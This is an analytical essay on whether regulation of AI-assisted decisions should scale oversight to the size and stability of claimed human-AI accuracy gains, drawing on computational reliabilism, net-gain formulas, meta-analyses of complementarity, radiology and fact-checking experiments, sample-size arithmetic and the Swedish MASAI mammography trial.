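# Scaling the regulation of AI-assisted decisions to the size and stability of their claimed benefits

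## The proposal to scale oversight to the size and stability of a gain

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system gives advice and a person makes the decision. For example, a dermatologist photographs a mole, a program classifies the image as benign or malignant, and the dermatologist decides whether to remove the mole. The company that sells the program will usually claim that dermatologists make fewer mistakes with it. A hospital considering buying the program and a regulator setting rules for its use both have to decide how much weight to give that claim.

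The claim can mean two things, depending on what the final decisions of the human-AI team, here the dermatologist and the program, are compared with. Augmentation means that the team errs less often than the dermatologist alone. Complementarity, which some authors call synergy, means that the team errs less often than either the dermatologist or the program alone. If the dermatologist errs in 12% of cases, the program in 4% and the team in 7%, the seller's claim is true in the sense of augmentation, but patients would do better if the clinic followed the program alone. Such cases are not unusual, since experiments find augmentation much more often than complementarity.

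A gain can also be fragile, meaning that it is statistically uncertain or may vanish when the program, its users, the cases or the setting change. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) describes a screen that labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may well conclude beyond reasonable doubt that the object is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. So the same program can do well in a trial with experts and badly with less experienced users. Another, slower reason is deskilling, the loss of a person's unaided ability through reliance on a tool. Deskilling can also inflate the measured gain. If dermatologists get worse at reading moles by themselves, the program appears to help them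 more, although no patient is better off.

Regulators can respond to such doubts by requiring human oversight, in which a person supervises a system's outputs and can question or override them, as when a senior dermatologist rereads a sample of the images. They can also require testing before release, monitoring, incident reports, or limits on the tasks, cases, users and settings for which the system may be used. Here, "oversight requirements" means all of these duties, including human oversight. The proposal below starts with a system's benefit when deciding how heavy these requirements should be, though another obvious starting point is the harm a mistake could do.

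### A rule about small and fragile gains

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) want policy to keep a human-AI team's accuracy gains commensurate with the mental effort and institutional work that sustain them. Small or fragile gains, they argue, should lead to a narrower scope of use and stronger oversight requirements. That is nearly all they write about the rule itself, which comes at the end of a long argument about when people should believe such a team's output. Most of the rule's consequences have to be worked out from that argument. For instance, they do not say that a large and stable gain should lead to lighter duties, though a rule that scales duties to gains would seem to need this.

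Their concern with stability is easier to follow, because a record of success covers only one version of a program, with certain users and certain cases. Model updates, a different mix of patients and changes in users' habits can all quickly reduce the gain. For high-stakes uses, the three authors therefore want duties that last as long as the program is in use: monitoring it, reporting incidents, documenting updates, validating it again when something important changes, and keeping its users competent.

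Proportionality is also a legal test, though it only partly resembles this proposal. EU law applies this test to measures that limit fundamental rights. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which advises EU lawmakers on privacy, explains how the test works for laws on personal data. According to its *Guidance for co-legislators on key elements of legislative proposals* (2025), a measure must be suitable, meaning capable of achieving its aim, which is very often "not a difficult test to pass". It must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim just as effectively. It must also be balanced, meaning that the importance of the aim is in proportion to the seriousness of the interference with people's rights. In earlier guidelines, the EDPS (2019) adds that lawmakers have not properly carried out the test unless they assess how well existing measures already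 serve the purpose. Anyone who claims a benefit therefore has to measure it against existing practice.

The EDPS comes close to this proposal in places. When a measure is disproportionate, the EDPS (2020) suggests safeguards such as a smaller scope, an expiry date or specific oversight arrangements. The EDPS also gives the example of Prüm II, a plan for police forces in the EU to exchange data automatically. It found too little proof that the automated searching of police records was necessary, and it held that lawmakers would have to add strong safeguards if they went ahead anyway. It called for heavier conditions because the case for the benefit was weak, as Ferrario, Facchini and Durán recommend.

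But the legal test weighs a benefit against harm to the people whose rights are at stake, while the three authors weigh it against the effort of the people who run the system. They account for the dermatologist's patient mainly through the error rate. The legal test can also rule a measure out. Under the EDPS guidelines, lawmakers should not propose a measure until they have shown that it is necessary, and a court can strike a measure down. The proposal includes no option to refuse a system, and even if a gain shrinks to almost nothing, the prescribed response is still tighter scope and stronger oversight.

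### Why a track record counts as evidence

The rule is based on computational reliabilism, the theory that a person has good grounds for accepting a computer's result when a reliable process produced it. The theory comes from process reliabilism, an older position in the theory of knowledge that holds the same about beliefs in general. A reliable process can make occasional mistakes, as long as it is usually right in the circumstances at hand.

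The theory responds to the practical difficulty that nobody can trace every step by which a large neural network reaches its output. Many people therefore demand transparency, hoping that an algorithm's functions and variables will explain its output. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, instead looks outside the algorithm for reasons to trust its output. People already do this with weather forecasts, as Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024) point out in *From understanding to justifying*. Someone can take an umbrella on a forecaster's word without understanding meteorology, as long as they have reason to trust the forecaster.

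A good score alone does not provide that reason. Durán and colleagues discuss a 2016 study in which Wu and Zhang trained a network to sort photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with about 90% accuracy. Law enforcement had supplied the photographs of criminals, while the others came from the web, so the network may have learned differences in recording conditions or expression. No sound theory connects faces with crime, and the study had not been peer reviewed.

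Each of these complaints corresponds to a type of evidence, which the theory calls "reliability indicators". Technical indicators concern how well a system performs and how its makers built and tested it, including whether the test data resemble the cases in which people will use it. Scientific indicators concern whether the task makes sense given what the field knows, for example that voices identify people but faces do not reveal criminality. Social indicators are the institutions and practices through which experts scrutinise a method, such as peer review, standards, certification and open dispute. A judge who cannot interpret a performance metric can still find out whether an examiner holds a certificate, and Durán and colleagues expect courts to rely mostly on such social evidence.

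Ferrario, Facchini and Durán extend the theory to teams. The whole interaction between person and program under a fixed protocol must now be reliable, and the person who needs grounds for belief is often a third party, such as the patient. A history of complementarity counts as a technical indicator, and it is strong evidence of reliability because it supports the counterfactual claim that more decisions would have gone wrong if either partner had worked alone. But it is only evidence, and a process can be reliable without it. No team can outperform a program that never errs, for example, yet a person who always defers to that program can still be part of a reliable process. An unreliable program can also contribute to a reliable team if the protocol limits its influence and sends doubtful cases to further review.

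One of their invented examples is a mathematics student who works with a free language model that makes plausible-looking mistakes. The student has it produce alternative computations, tries edge cases and checks the results against textbooks, and the two often correct each other. Complementarity is steady here, but the three authors rate the reliability of the process as low because nobody has validated the model for the task and no institution backs it. They rate the process in their dermatologist example as much more reliable, since the clinic regularly compares its doctors, the program and the teams, and discusses the errors.

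The rule has the same gaps as the theory behind it. Schmidt and Blatt object that the theory's defenders never specify how often a process must be right to count as reliable. They think the threshold must rise with the moral stakes, so a robot's radiation map needs a very high rate of true results when police send the robot into a suspected bomb laboratory. If they are right, any rule about oversight should account for the stakes, and a rule based only on the gain does not. Durán and colleagues concede that there is also no objective way to weigh one indicator against another. One examiner may prefer the more accurate system, while another prefers the one that researchers have studied more closely. A few indicators may also decide the verdict merely because the rest are unavailable.

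Rare disasters are harder still. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argues that one egregious error can destroy the grounds for trusting an algorithm, even if its success rate hardly changes. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, treats this as a serious objection and discusses the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket about 37 seconds after launch. Engineers had reused software that worked properly on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal velocity exceeded the largest number the software could store. Durán replies that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. In this case, formal verification of the reused module would have caught the fault. This reply may be enough to defend reliabilism, but the episode is also a good reason to be suspicious of fragile gains, since the software's record on one rocket was poor evidence of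 how it would perform on the next.

In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) argues that no one can judge a system's reliability without considering its internal features. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán answer that knowing how a system works internally can strengthen the case for it but is often optional, and that monitoring and escalation make failures detectable in time to act. Their answer relies heavily on oversight, so the resources that oversight requires matter.

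### Why complementarity should not be a target

The proposal advises regulators against requiring complementarity, even though it is such strong evidence. Complementarity is a yes-or-no test of whether a person and a program make fewer errors together than either makes alone, so a team can pass while being bad at its job. A person who errs in 40% of cases and a program that errs in 38% pass if together they err in 36%, but a team that errs in 1% fails if the program alone does equally well. A firm required to show complementarity would work on passing the test and could neglect everything else that makes a process reliable.

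The verdict also doesn't show how large the gain is or how much time, training and attention it takes. It can only be computed afterwards, from the correct answers and records of the person's own judgment, the program's advice and the team's final decision. A dermatologist examining a patient's mole has none of this for that mole and can only consult the team's record on past cases.

The three authors instead offer a reporting checklist of fourteen items, which a system's designers would complete before deployment. They would document the scope of use, the protocol for consulting the program and settling disagreements, and who may use it after what training. They would report error rates for the person, the program and the team, broken down by subgroup, because a good average can hide a group of patients for whom the team does badly. They would also report the size, stability and cost of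 any gain. The remaining items cover uncertain cases, the choice of what to predict and which fairness standard to use, updates, monitoring, fairness audits and responsibility for outcomes.

### Gross gain, net gain and lambda

The checklist includes two quantities that have formulas. The gross gain is the error of the better single performer minus the error of the team:

gross gain = min(human error, AI error) − team error

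The error can be the share of wrong decisions or any other measure that suits the task. A clinic might well prefer a measure on which a missed melanoma counts for more than a false alarm. The net gain then subtracts the cost of working together, which a factor called lambda (λ) converts into units of error:

net gain = gross gain − λ × cost

The cost may be measured in minutes, staff-hours or money, and may include second opinions, audits, documentation and the cases that staff had no time to handle. Lambda is the smallest reduction in error that an institution will accept in return for one more unit of cost. The three authors call the complementarity efficient when the net gain is positive.

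The following figures for the clinic are invented. The dermatologist is wrong in 12% of cases, the program in 9% and the team in 7%. The team's gross gain over the program alone is 0.09 − 0.07 = 0.02, or twenty fewer errors per 1,000 cases. Consulting the program takes four minutes a case, and the clinic has set lambda at 0.003 per minute. The deduction for time is therefore 4 × 0.003 = 0.012 in units of error, which leaves a net gain of 0.008.

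The paper describes several ways to choose a number like 0.003. An institution can write the exchange rate into its policy, for example by adding a minute of expert review only where that minute reduces error by a fixed amount. It can draw on decisions its field has already made, such as the limit health economists set on what a year of healthy life may cost. Or it can consult experts, affected people and oversight bodies and publish the reasoning.

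Lambda can be read as the ratio of two costs. If an error costs *v* and a minute of staff time costs *w*, the benefit per case is *v* × gross gain − *w* × minutes. Dividing by *v* gives the net gain formula, with λ = *w*/*v*. A lambda of 0.003 per minute implies that avoiding one error is worth about 333 minutes of work, or five and a half hours. That seems far too little for a missed melanoma and rather a lot for a misfiled form. A higher *v* lowers lambda, which casts some doubt on a remark by the three authors. They associate high values of lambda with high-risk institutions such as hospitals, where interaction is expensive, but errors are expensive there too.

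Institutions can reasonably choose different values of lambda, so a claim of efficiency means little unless it comes with the value used and the reasons for it. The hypothetical team breaks even at a lambda of 0.02/4 = 0.005. On the same data, a clinic that uses 0.003 will call the team efficient and a clinic that uses 0.006 will call it inefficient. A seller free to pick lambda after seeing the results could always choose a value that makes the team look efficient. The checklist therefore covers the value, the method used to set it and how often the institution will revisit it.

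Neither formula has a term for stability. Both use the errors measured on one set of cases, and on a set of 500, a gross gain of 0.02 amounts to ten decisions. A gain that has held up for years in many clinics has the same value in the formulas as a gain of the same size from one short trial. The three authors include stability on the checklist but let the reader decide how much weight to give a fragile gain.

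### When required review uses up the gain

Suppose a regulator applies the rule, regards a gain of 0.02 as small, and orders a second look at every case, which takes three more minutes.

| Situation | Gross gain | Minutes per case | Cost in units of error | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team as it was | 0.02 | 4 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| Same team with required review | 0.02 | 7 | 0.021 | −0.001 |
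| Team with a larger gain and the same review | 0.05 | 7 | 0.021 | 0.029 |

Requiring a second look wipes out the small gain but not the large one. A clinic that does the calculation will stop using the program with the small gain, so what looked like a condition on use ends up filtering out such programs. These figures assume that the second look catches no mistakes. If it lowered the team's error rate from 7% to 6.1%, the benefit would offset the burden of the review. Review is purely a drain on the gain only when it corrects few mistakes.

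The choice of comparator matters as much as the minutes spent on review. The gross gain compares the team with the program alone, because the program performs better alone than the dermatologist does. But many hospitals would not let the program decide alone, so their realistic alternative is the unaided dermatologist. The team's lead over the unaided dermatologist is 0.05, which is large enough to leave a comfortable net gain after the same review.

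It is unclear whether Ferrario, Facchini and Durán intend to filter out marginal uses. They want gains to be commensurate with burdens, and they hold that a small gain at a high cost may carry little weight as evidence of reliability. But they present tighter scope and stronger oversight as conditions for a use that goes ahead. They also allow for teams with little complementarity that rely mostly on accurate people, strict validation and careful scoping. If they had wanted to exclude marginal uses, they could have set a minimum net gain, which would have been a simpler rule. The filter looks like a side effect of combining a measure that counts costs with a rule that raises them. It could even reinforce itself, because the required review lowers the net gain, and a regulator who goes by the net gain would then see grounds for more review. To avoid this, the regulator would have to base duties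 on the gain before those duties applied.

Narrowing the scope, by contrast, can increase the net gain. Suppose that in every 1,000 images, all twenty avoided errors are among 300 difficult ones. If the clinic uses the team only for those 300, the gross gain is 20/300, or about 0.067 per image, and the net gain is about 0.046 even at seven minutes a case. The rule prescribes extra review and a narrower scope together, but a narrower scope may preserve a small gain that extra review would eliminate.

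Some duties also take the same staff time however many cases there are. A yearly audit that takes 200 staff-hours adds twelve minutes per case in a clinic with 1,000 cases and 36 seconds in a hospital group with 20,000. At the same lambda, it cancels the clinic's gain and barely reduces the hospital group's. The filter would then select for the size of the institution, which is unrelated to the quality of the advice.

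### A reliable process with a small gain

Another example invented by the three authors poses a problem for their own rule. A forensic laboratory compares short, noisy recordings of robbery calls with interviews of suspects. An automatic speaker-recognition tool produces a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the speech features are if the same person is speaking in both recordings than if two different people are. A certified examiner checks the quality of the recordings, looks for artifacts and documents the assessment for court. The examiner is consistently accurate, and so is the tool within the conditions the laboratory has validated it for. They usually agree, so together they do only slightly better than the better of the two does alone.

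Each further round of checking to get that slight gain uses scarce expert time, has to stand up to cross-examination, and delays investigations and hearings. The three authors conclude that the laboratory should welcome complementarity where it takes little extra effort but should not pursue it as a goal. Other safeguards make the process highly reliable: validated limits of use, rules about when the tool must abstain, peer review, proficiency tests, version control and fixed conventions for reports.

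Real forensic practice is similar. Durán and colleagues, three of whom work at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, describe a process in which software extracts acoustic features from each recording, a neural network turns them into a representation of the speaker, and a statistical model compares the two representations and gives a score. The examiner then gathers recordings of known speakers in conditions like those of the case, using some to convert the score into a likelihood ratio and the rest to test how well the method performs in such conditions. If the examiner overlooks a condition that matters, the computed strength of the evidence may be too high or too low. None of this demanding work depends on how far the team outperforms the tool. The laboratory might not even be able to measure that difference. Durán and colleagues note that examiners can run a large number of tests on the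 automatic method, but that this is infeasible for the human method, and the formula for the gross gain requires a good estimate of human error.

The laboratory has to be strict because a wrong result could help convict an innocent person, and it would have to be just as strict if the gain were large. A defender of the rule could reply that the example fits it, since the gain is small, the scope narrow and the oversight strict, but that fit is a coincidence. Read literally, the rule would add duties to a process that the rule's proponents already consider highly reliable, and would cause more of the delay they complain about.

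Many other cases will probably look like this one, because the gross gain can never exceed the error rate of the better single performer. If that performer errs in 1% of cases, the gain cannot exceed 0.01, so the most accurate practices will always show small gains. A regulator needs to know whether a gain of 0.01 means that the program contributes little or that there was little error left to remove, but cannot tell from the gross gain alone.

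## How large human-AI gains are in experiments and what it takes to verify them

Computing a gross gain requires three error rates on the same task: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI's help. Most experimenters don't measure the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 451 experiments on people working with generative AI, and researchers had tested the AI alone in only 54 of them. The other 397 can provide evidence that people do better with AI than without it (augmentation), but not that the team does better than both the person and the AI alone (complementarity).

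### What the experiments add up to

*AutoAnalysis* is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, that AI agents carry out and update as new papers appear. Its 26 October 2026 release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 on a standardised scale (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). In the 171 results that allow the comparison, people with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

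The scale is Hedges' g:

g = correction × (team's average score − baseline's average score) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical spread of scores within the groups, and the correction shrinks the result slightly because small samples exaggerate it. A g of 0.53 means the average assisted person scores about half a standard deviation above the average unaided one. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person does better than about 70% of unaided people.

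Standardising lets researchers pool exam marks with completion times, but it makes the result hard to use in regulation. Regulators can't put 0.53 into the net gain formula without knowing the standard deviation of the original measure. If dermatologists' error rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means two fewer errors per 100 cases, compared with five fewer if the standard deviation is 10 points.

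The true effect also differs a great deal from one experiment to the next. In the two comparisons, 92.9% and 93.8% of the variation comes from something other than sampling error. The narrow interval around 0.53 is for the average effect across experiments, so it is a poor forecast for any one clinic.

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for study features associated with larger gains. Augmentation was larger when the AI alone outperformed the person alone, mostly in tasks where people choose among fixed options. Augmentation and complementarity were both larger when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. Augmentation was also larger when the AI gave explanations, and paid online workers gained less than other participants. The researchers tested each feature separately without correcting for the number of tests, and features overlap across studies, so these associations are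 leads to test in future experiments.

The same three researchers had found much the same pattern two years earlier in a review done by hand. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) collected 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the team. Augmentation was 0.64, and the team's effect relative to the better of the two alone was −0.23. The two reviews have almost no studies in common. The earlier one is closer to the dermatologist's situation, since it mostly covers older, non-generative AI and about 85% of its results come from decision tasks.

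An automated review can carry early mistakes through every later stage, and the agents in this one screened 15,495 records. An auditing agent from a different company's model family rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. But finding no such errors in 30 papers is still compatible with errors in nearly one paper in ten, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that different models may make the same mistakes. They also found that smaller experiments reported more augmentation, which often happens when disappointing small studies go unpublished, although a second test detected no missing studies. When they removed 8 outlying experiments, the shortfall against the better performer shrank from −0.35 to −0.20. The direction of both results is therefore more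 reliable than their size.

### One experiment, several gains

The same result can count as a large gain or a loss, depending on the baseline. For example, the AI was right about 73% of the time in each of three tasks, two from an experiment in the 2024 review and one from a study of fact-checking.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Gain over the person | Gain over the better of the two |
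|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 9 points | 9 points |
| Checking factual statements | 69% | 73% | 72% | 3 points | −1 point |

A seller who reports only augmentation would call the hotel-review program the most useful of the three, even though users would have done better by following it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the program, while weaker performers overrule it at the wrong times. This fits the averages in their 2024 review, where teams outperformed both members when the person was stronger (0.46) but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54).

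The fact-checking study, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), adds another baseline, in which people and the AI divide the cases but people get no advice. Online participants were paid to judge statements drawn from Wikipedia, with or without probabilities from the language model GPT-4o. In the best arrangement, the AI decided the statements it was confident about, and people judged the rest with its assessment in front of them. This was right 74.9% of the time, better than either people or the AI alone. When people judged their share without any advice, accuracy was 74.7%, a difference well within chance. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from dividing up the cases rather than from the advice, which a comparison with only people alone and the AI alone could not have shown.

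The gain also depended on the AI model. It was statistically solid in 2024, but the researchers estimated that it would nearly disappear with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026 that got about 86% of the statements right when it could search the web. People would still do better than the model on 14% of statements, but only slightly, so the best combination would barely outperform full automation.

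Augmentation is still the relevant measure where the AI is not allowed to decide alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues consider it appropriate for high-stakes settings. But a regulator should also ask for the AI's own error rate, because without it nobody can tell whether the person is improving on the AI's advice or making the decision worse.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People do not always do better with a good adviser. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues report an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays. At different times, the radiologists saw a program's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced specialists.

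The program alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its advice moved their estimates about 18% closer to its own, but did not make them more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the program did not receive, did improve their accuracy. A statistical rule that combined the radiologists' unaided judgments with the program's would have outperformed the program alone.

The flat average concealed effects that cancelled out. Advice helped when the program was confident that a condition was absent, and it did harm when the program was unsure. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists revise their beliefs:

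log-odds with advice = b × evidence from the program + d × log-odds without advice

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that the condition is present. Someone who combines the two sources perfectly has b = d = 1 and counts only what the program adds to their own knowledge. The radiologists gave the program far too little weight, with an estimated b of 0.26 for its evidence and d of 0.88 for their own. The model fit best when it assumed that they treated the program's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

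Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who sees a shadow on an X-ray puts the chance at 80%. A program estimates 60% from the same shadow. Its lower estimate should probably make the radiologist less worried. But 60% is far above the 20% base rate, so a radiologist who treats it as a separate finding counts it as further evidence of disease. Going from 20% to 60% multiplies the odds by six, which raises the radiologist's estimate from 80% to 96%. Even if the radiologist gives the program's evidence only about a quarter of its proper weight, the estimate still rises to 86%.

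With underweighting alone, each revision would go in the right direction but not far enough. Double counting can send it in the wrong direction. The researchers estimated that this could happen in 22.5% of readings, and advice reduced accuracy in those readings. They also calculated who should handle each case, given how radiologists actually behave, and assigned most cases to the program alone or to an unaided radiologist, and few to a radiologist with advice.

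Part of the remedy may be to change the program. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), by Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, develops a theory in which advice helps or harms depending on the AI's ability and how much its knowledge overlaps with the person's. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker program may produce a better team if it is trained on information that the person lacks. In that case, a regulator who compared only the programs' accuracy would prefer the one that produces the worse team.

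The radiologists were reading old cases through an experimental interface. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studies a system in clinical use for detecting blood clots in the lungs and notes that evidence from real deployments remains limited. It also finds that patterns of agreement between radiologists and the AI change over time, so a gain measured in the first month may not last.

### Teams that beat both members

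Results are better in studies where people can question the AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. Alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama-3.1-8B 39%. GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points and Llama by 16.

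Both figures are gains over the person alone. Their order reverses when the comparison is with the person or the model, whichever does better alone. The average person outperforms Llama, so the gain with Llama is still 16 points. GPT-4o outperforms the average person by about 15 points, which reduces its gain to roughly 8 or 9. The weaker model may therefore have produced more complementarity, but the estimates are too uncertain to be sure.

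Copying doesn't explain these gains, because people also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older dataset in which 1,621 people received a recommendation with an explanation but could not reply. These teams did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. On average, the teams had beaten both people alone and the AI alone, but on one of the three tasks, a test of logical reasoning, that result did not hold up once the researchers allowed for the particular choice of questions. A program that labels a mole benign or malignant also gives one-way advice, so the gains from conversation are weak evidence for it. The logical reasoning result is also a warning that a gain measured on a single set of images may not hold for others.

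The other hopeful line of work concerns practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. In a typical study, participants had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct, so they had little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

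Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss relative to the better single performer (−0.31). Explanations with feedback were associated with a gain of 0.30, but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, and only 24 results combined the two. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so another difference between them could explain the result. It is still plausible that feedback helps, and if it does, short laboratory studies may underestimate what experienced teams can do.

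Dermatologists would find the remedy hard to apply fully because they get laboratory results for the moles they remove but usually not for those they leave. They therefore learn about their false alarms much sooner than about their misses, and Berger and colleagues warn that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning. A regulator could still require training on old cases with known outcomes, which would be cheap compared with paying a second reader for every image.

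### How many cases a small gain takes

Suppose the clinic from the earlier example wants to prove that its team errs in 7% of cases and the program alone in 9%. It assigns some cases to the team and others to the program. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference where there is none, and it wants an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting the gain if it is real. The standard approximation is:

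cases per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values for the 5% risk and the 80% power. For error rates of 9% and 7%, the bracket is 0.0819 + 0.0651 = 0.147. Dividing by 0.02² gives 367.5, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 2,900 cases in each group.

| Claim | Error rates | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|
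| The team beats the unaided dermatologist | 12% and 7% | 540 |
| The team beats the program | 9% and 7% | 2,900 |
| The team beats the program by half as much | 9% and 8% | 12,200 |
| The team beats a very accurate program | 1% and 0.8% | 35,000 |

Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to verify it, because the formula divides by the square of the gain. For the same team, a seller can establish augmentation with less than a fifth of the cases that complementarity requires. This gives sellers a reason, besides the flattering figure, to leave out the comparison with the program alone.

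A study that is too small can miss a real gain, and it tends to exaggerate the gain when it does find one. With 500 cases in each group, the clinic would detect its true gain of 2 points only about one time in five. Only an observed gain of at least 3.4 points would be statistically significant, so every successful study would overstate the benefit. A regulator who read only the successful studies would classify the gain as larger than it is.

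Net gains are even harder to verify. In the earlier example, the time spent on the program was equivalent to 1.2 points of error, which left a net gain of 0.8 points. To show that the net gain is positive, the clinic has to show that the gross gain exceeds 1.2 points. At the same statistical power, this takes about 18,000 cases in each group, even if the 1.2-point figure is exact.

Paired designs, in which the team and the program judge the same cases, need far fewer cases. Only those where the two disagree help show which is better. If the team corrects the program in 3% of cases and spoils a correct answer in 1%, about 780 cases are enough to confirm the same 2-point gain. If the team corrects 5% and spoils 3%, about 1,570 are needed. The program can process every image at almost no extra cost, so a paired design is the obvious way to compare it with the team.

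Comparing the team with the unaided person is harder, because the same person has to read each case twice and may remember it. In one version of the radiology experiment, Agarwal and colleagues made radiologists wait at least two weeks before they saw a patient's X-ray again. The researchers compared each radiologist with themselves because skill varies so much, and recruiting enough radiologists for separate groups would have been too expensive. All the figures above assume that cases are independent. If each dermatologist reads 100 cases and they have slightly different habits, the required number of cases can easily double.

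In the second stage of the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues collected 80,000 judgments across five arrangements, which gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.4 points. The sample was large enough to confirm the value of automating some decisions, but not to tell whether the 0.2-point gain from the AI's advice was real.

The two conditions in the rule about small or fragile gains will often coincide, because a small gain measured in a study of ordinary size will nearly always be statistically uncertain too. A firm can remove the uncertainty only by paying for a much larger study, and the gain will still be small. The rule therefore gives firms little reason to gather better evidence about small gains, unless it is more lenient toward proven small gains than unproven ones.

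### When more human review adds errors

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán want stronger oversight where gains are small, but this rule may do harm if the program is more accurate than the person. A team may have a small or negative gain because the person overrules the program when it is right, and requiring more human review gives the person more chances to do so. In the fact-checking experiment, people made every decision with the AI's advice and got 72.3% right. Letting the AI judge the statements it was confident about on its own raised this to 74.9%. Radiologists with advice likewise did worse than the program alone in the cases where it was most confident that a condition was absent.

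This objection applies to review in which a person can change individual decisions, but not to monitoring, incident reports or tests after an update, which leave those decisions unchanged. It is also weaker when the reviewer has information that the program lacks, as the benefit of the clinical history shows. A second look at the same image is more doubtful, because double counting is most likely there.

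Defenders of review can reply that an error rate leaves out much of what review is for. Suppose that in 1,000 images a program misses 10 melanomas and raises 30 false alarms, and a reviewer's corrections change this to 5 misses and 45 false alarms. The error rate rises from 4% to 5%, but if the clinic considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm, measured in false alarms, falls from 130 to 95. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, where keeping people involved may be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even though the AI is more accurate on average.

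Accountability and contestability are also good reasons for human involvement, because someone has to answer for the decision, and a patient or defendant who challenges it needs someone with the authority to reconsider it. But neither requires a human override in every case. A named doctor can be responsible for how a clinic uses its program, and a reviewer can re-examine the decisions that people dispute. Where the program is more accurate than people, these arrangements would reduce accuracy far less than having a person review every decision.

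Detecting rare failures is the most important part of the reply and the least certain. Participants in the fact-checking experiment spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was confident it was true than when the AI was undecided, so they would have scrutinized the AI's confident mistakes least. Gérard Cachon, who studies business operations, argues in Wharton Human AI Research's discussion that better AI makes this worse because workers learn that careful checking seldom finds an error, and employers have to pay more to keep them careful.

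Ordinary trials are a poor way to find out whether reviewers catch such failures. If review cuts the rate of a disastrous error from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, a trial needs about 47,000 cases in each group to confirm the reduction. A clinic could instead plant 200 known mistakes among the program's outputs and count how many its reviewers catch, which would measure their detection rate to within about 7 percentage points. This works only if the reviewers don't know which cases are planted and the mistakes resemble those the program makes. The second condition is hard to meet for failures nobody has seen yet.

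## AI in breast screening and colonoscopy

Breast screening programmes can count some of their readers' mistakes without deliberately introducing any, because many of the cancers that readers miss are diagnosed before the next screening. Doctors call these interval cancers. Their rate was the main outcome of MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish randomised trial with nearly 106,000 women. AI for colonoscopy has been tested in many more trials, but none has shown that patients get fewer cancers. The two uses test the proposal well because the evidence for their benefits differs so much.

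### How the Swedish trial sorted mammograms

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Half of the participants in the MASAI trial received this standard double reading. For the other half, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). At scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to switch on the marks only after studying the image themselves. If an examination was in the riskiest 1%, they were to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

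The radiologists made the final decision and often disagreed with the program. They recalled only 39% of the women in the riskiest group.

In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results on interval cancers, with two years of follow-up, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The last three rows of the table come from their paper and the others from Hernström and colleagues.

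| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
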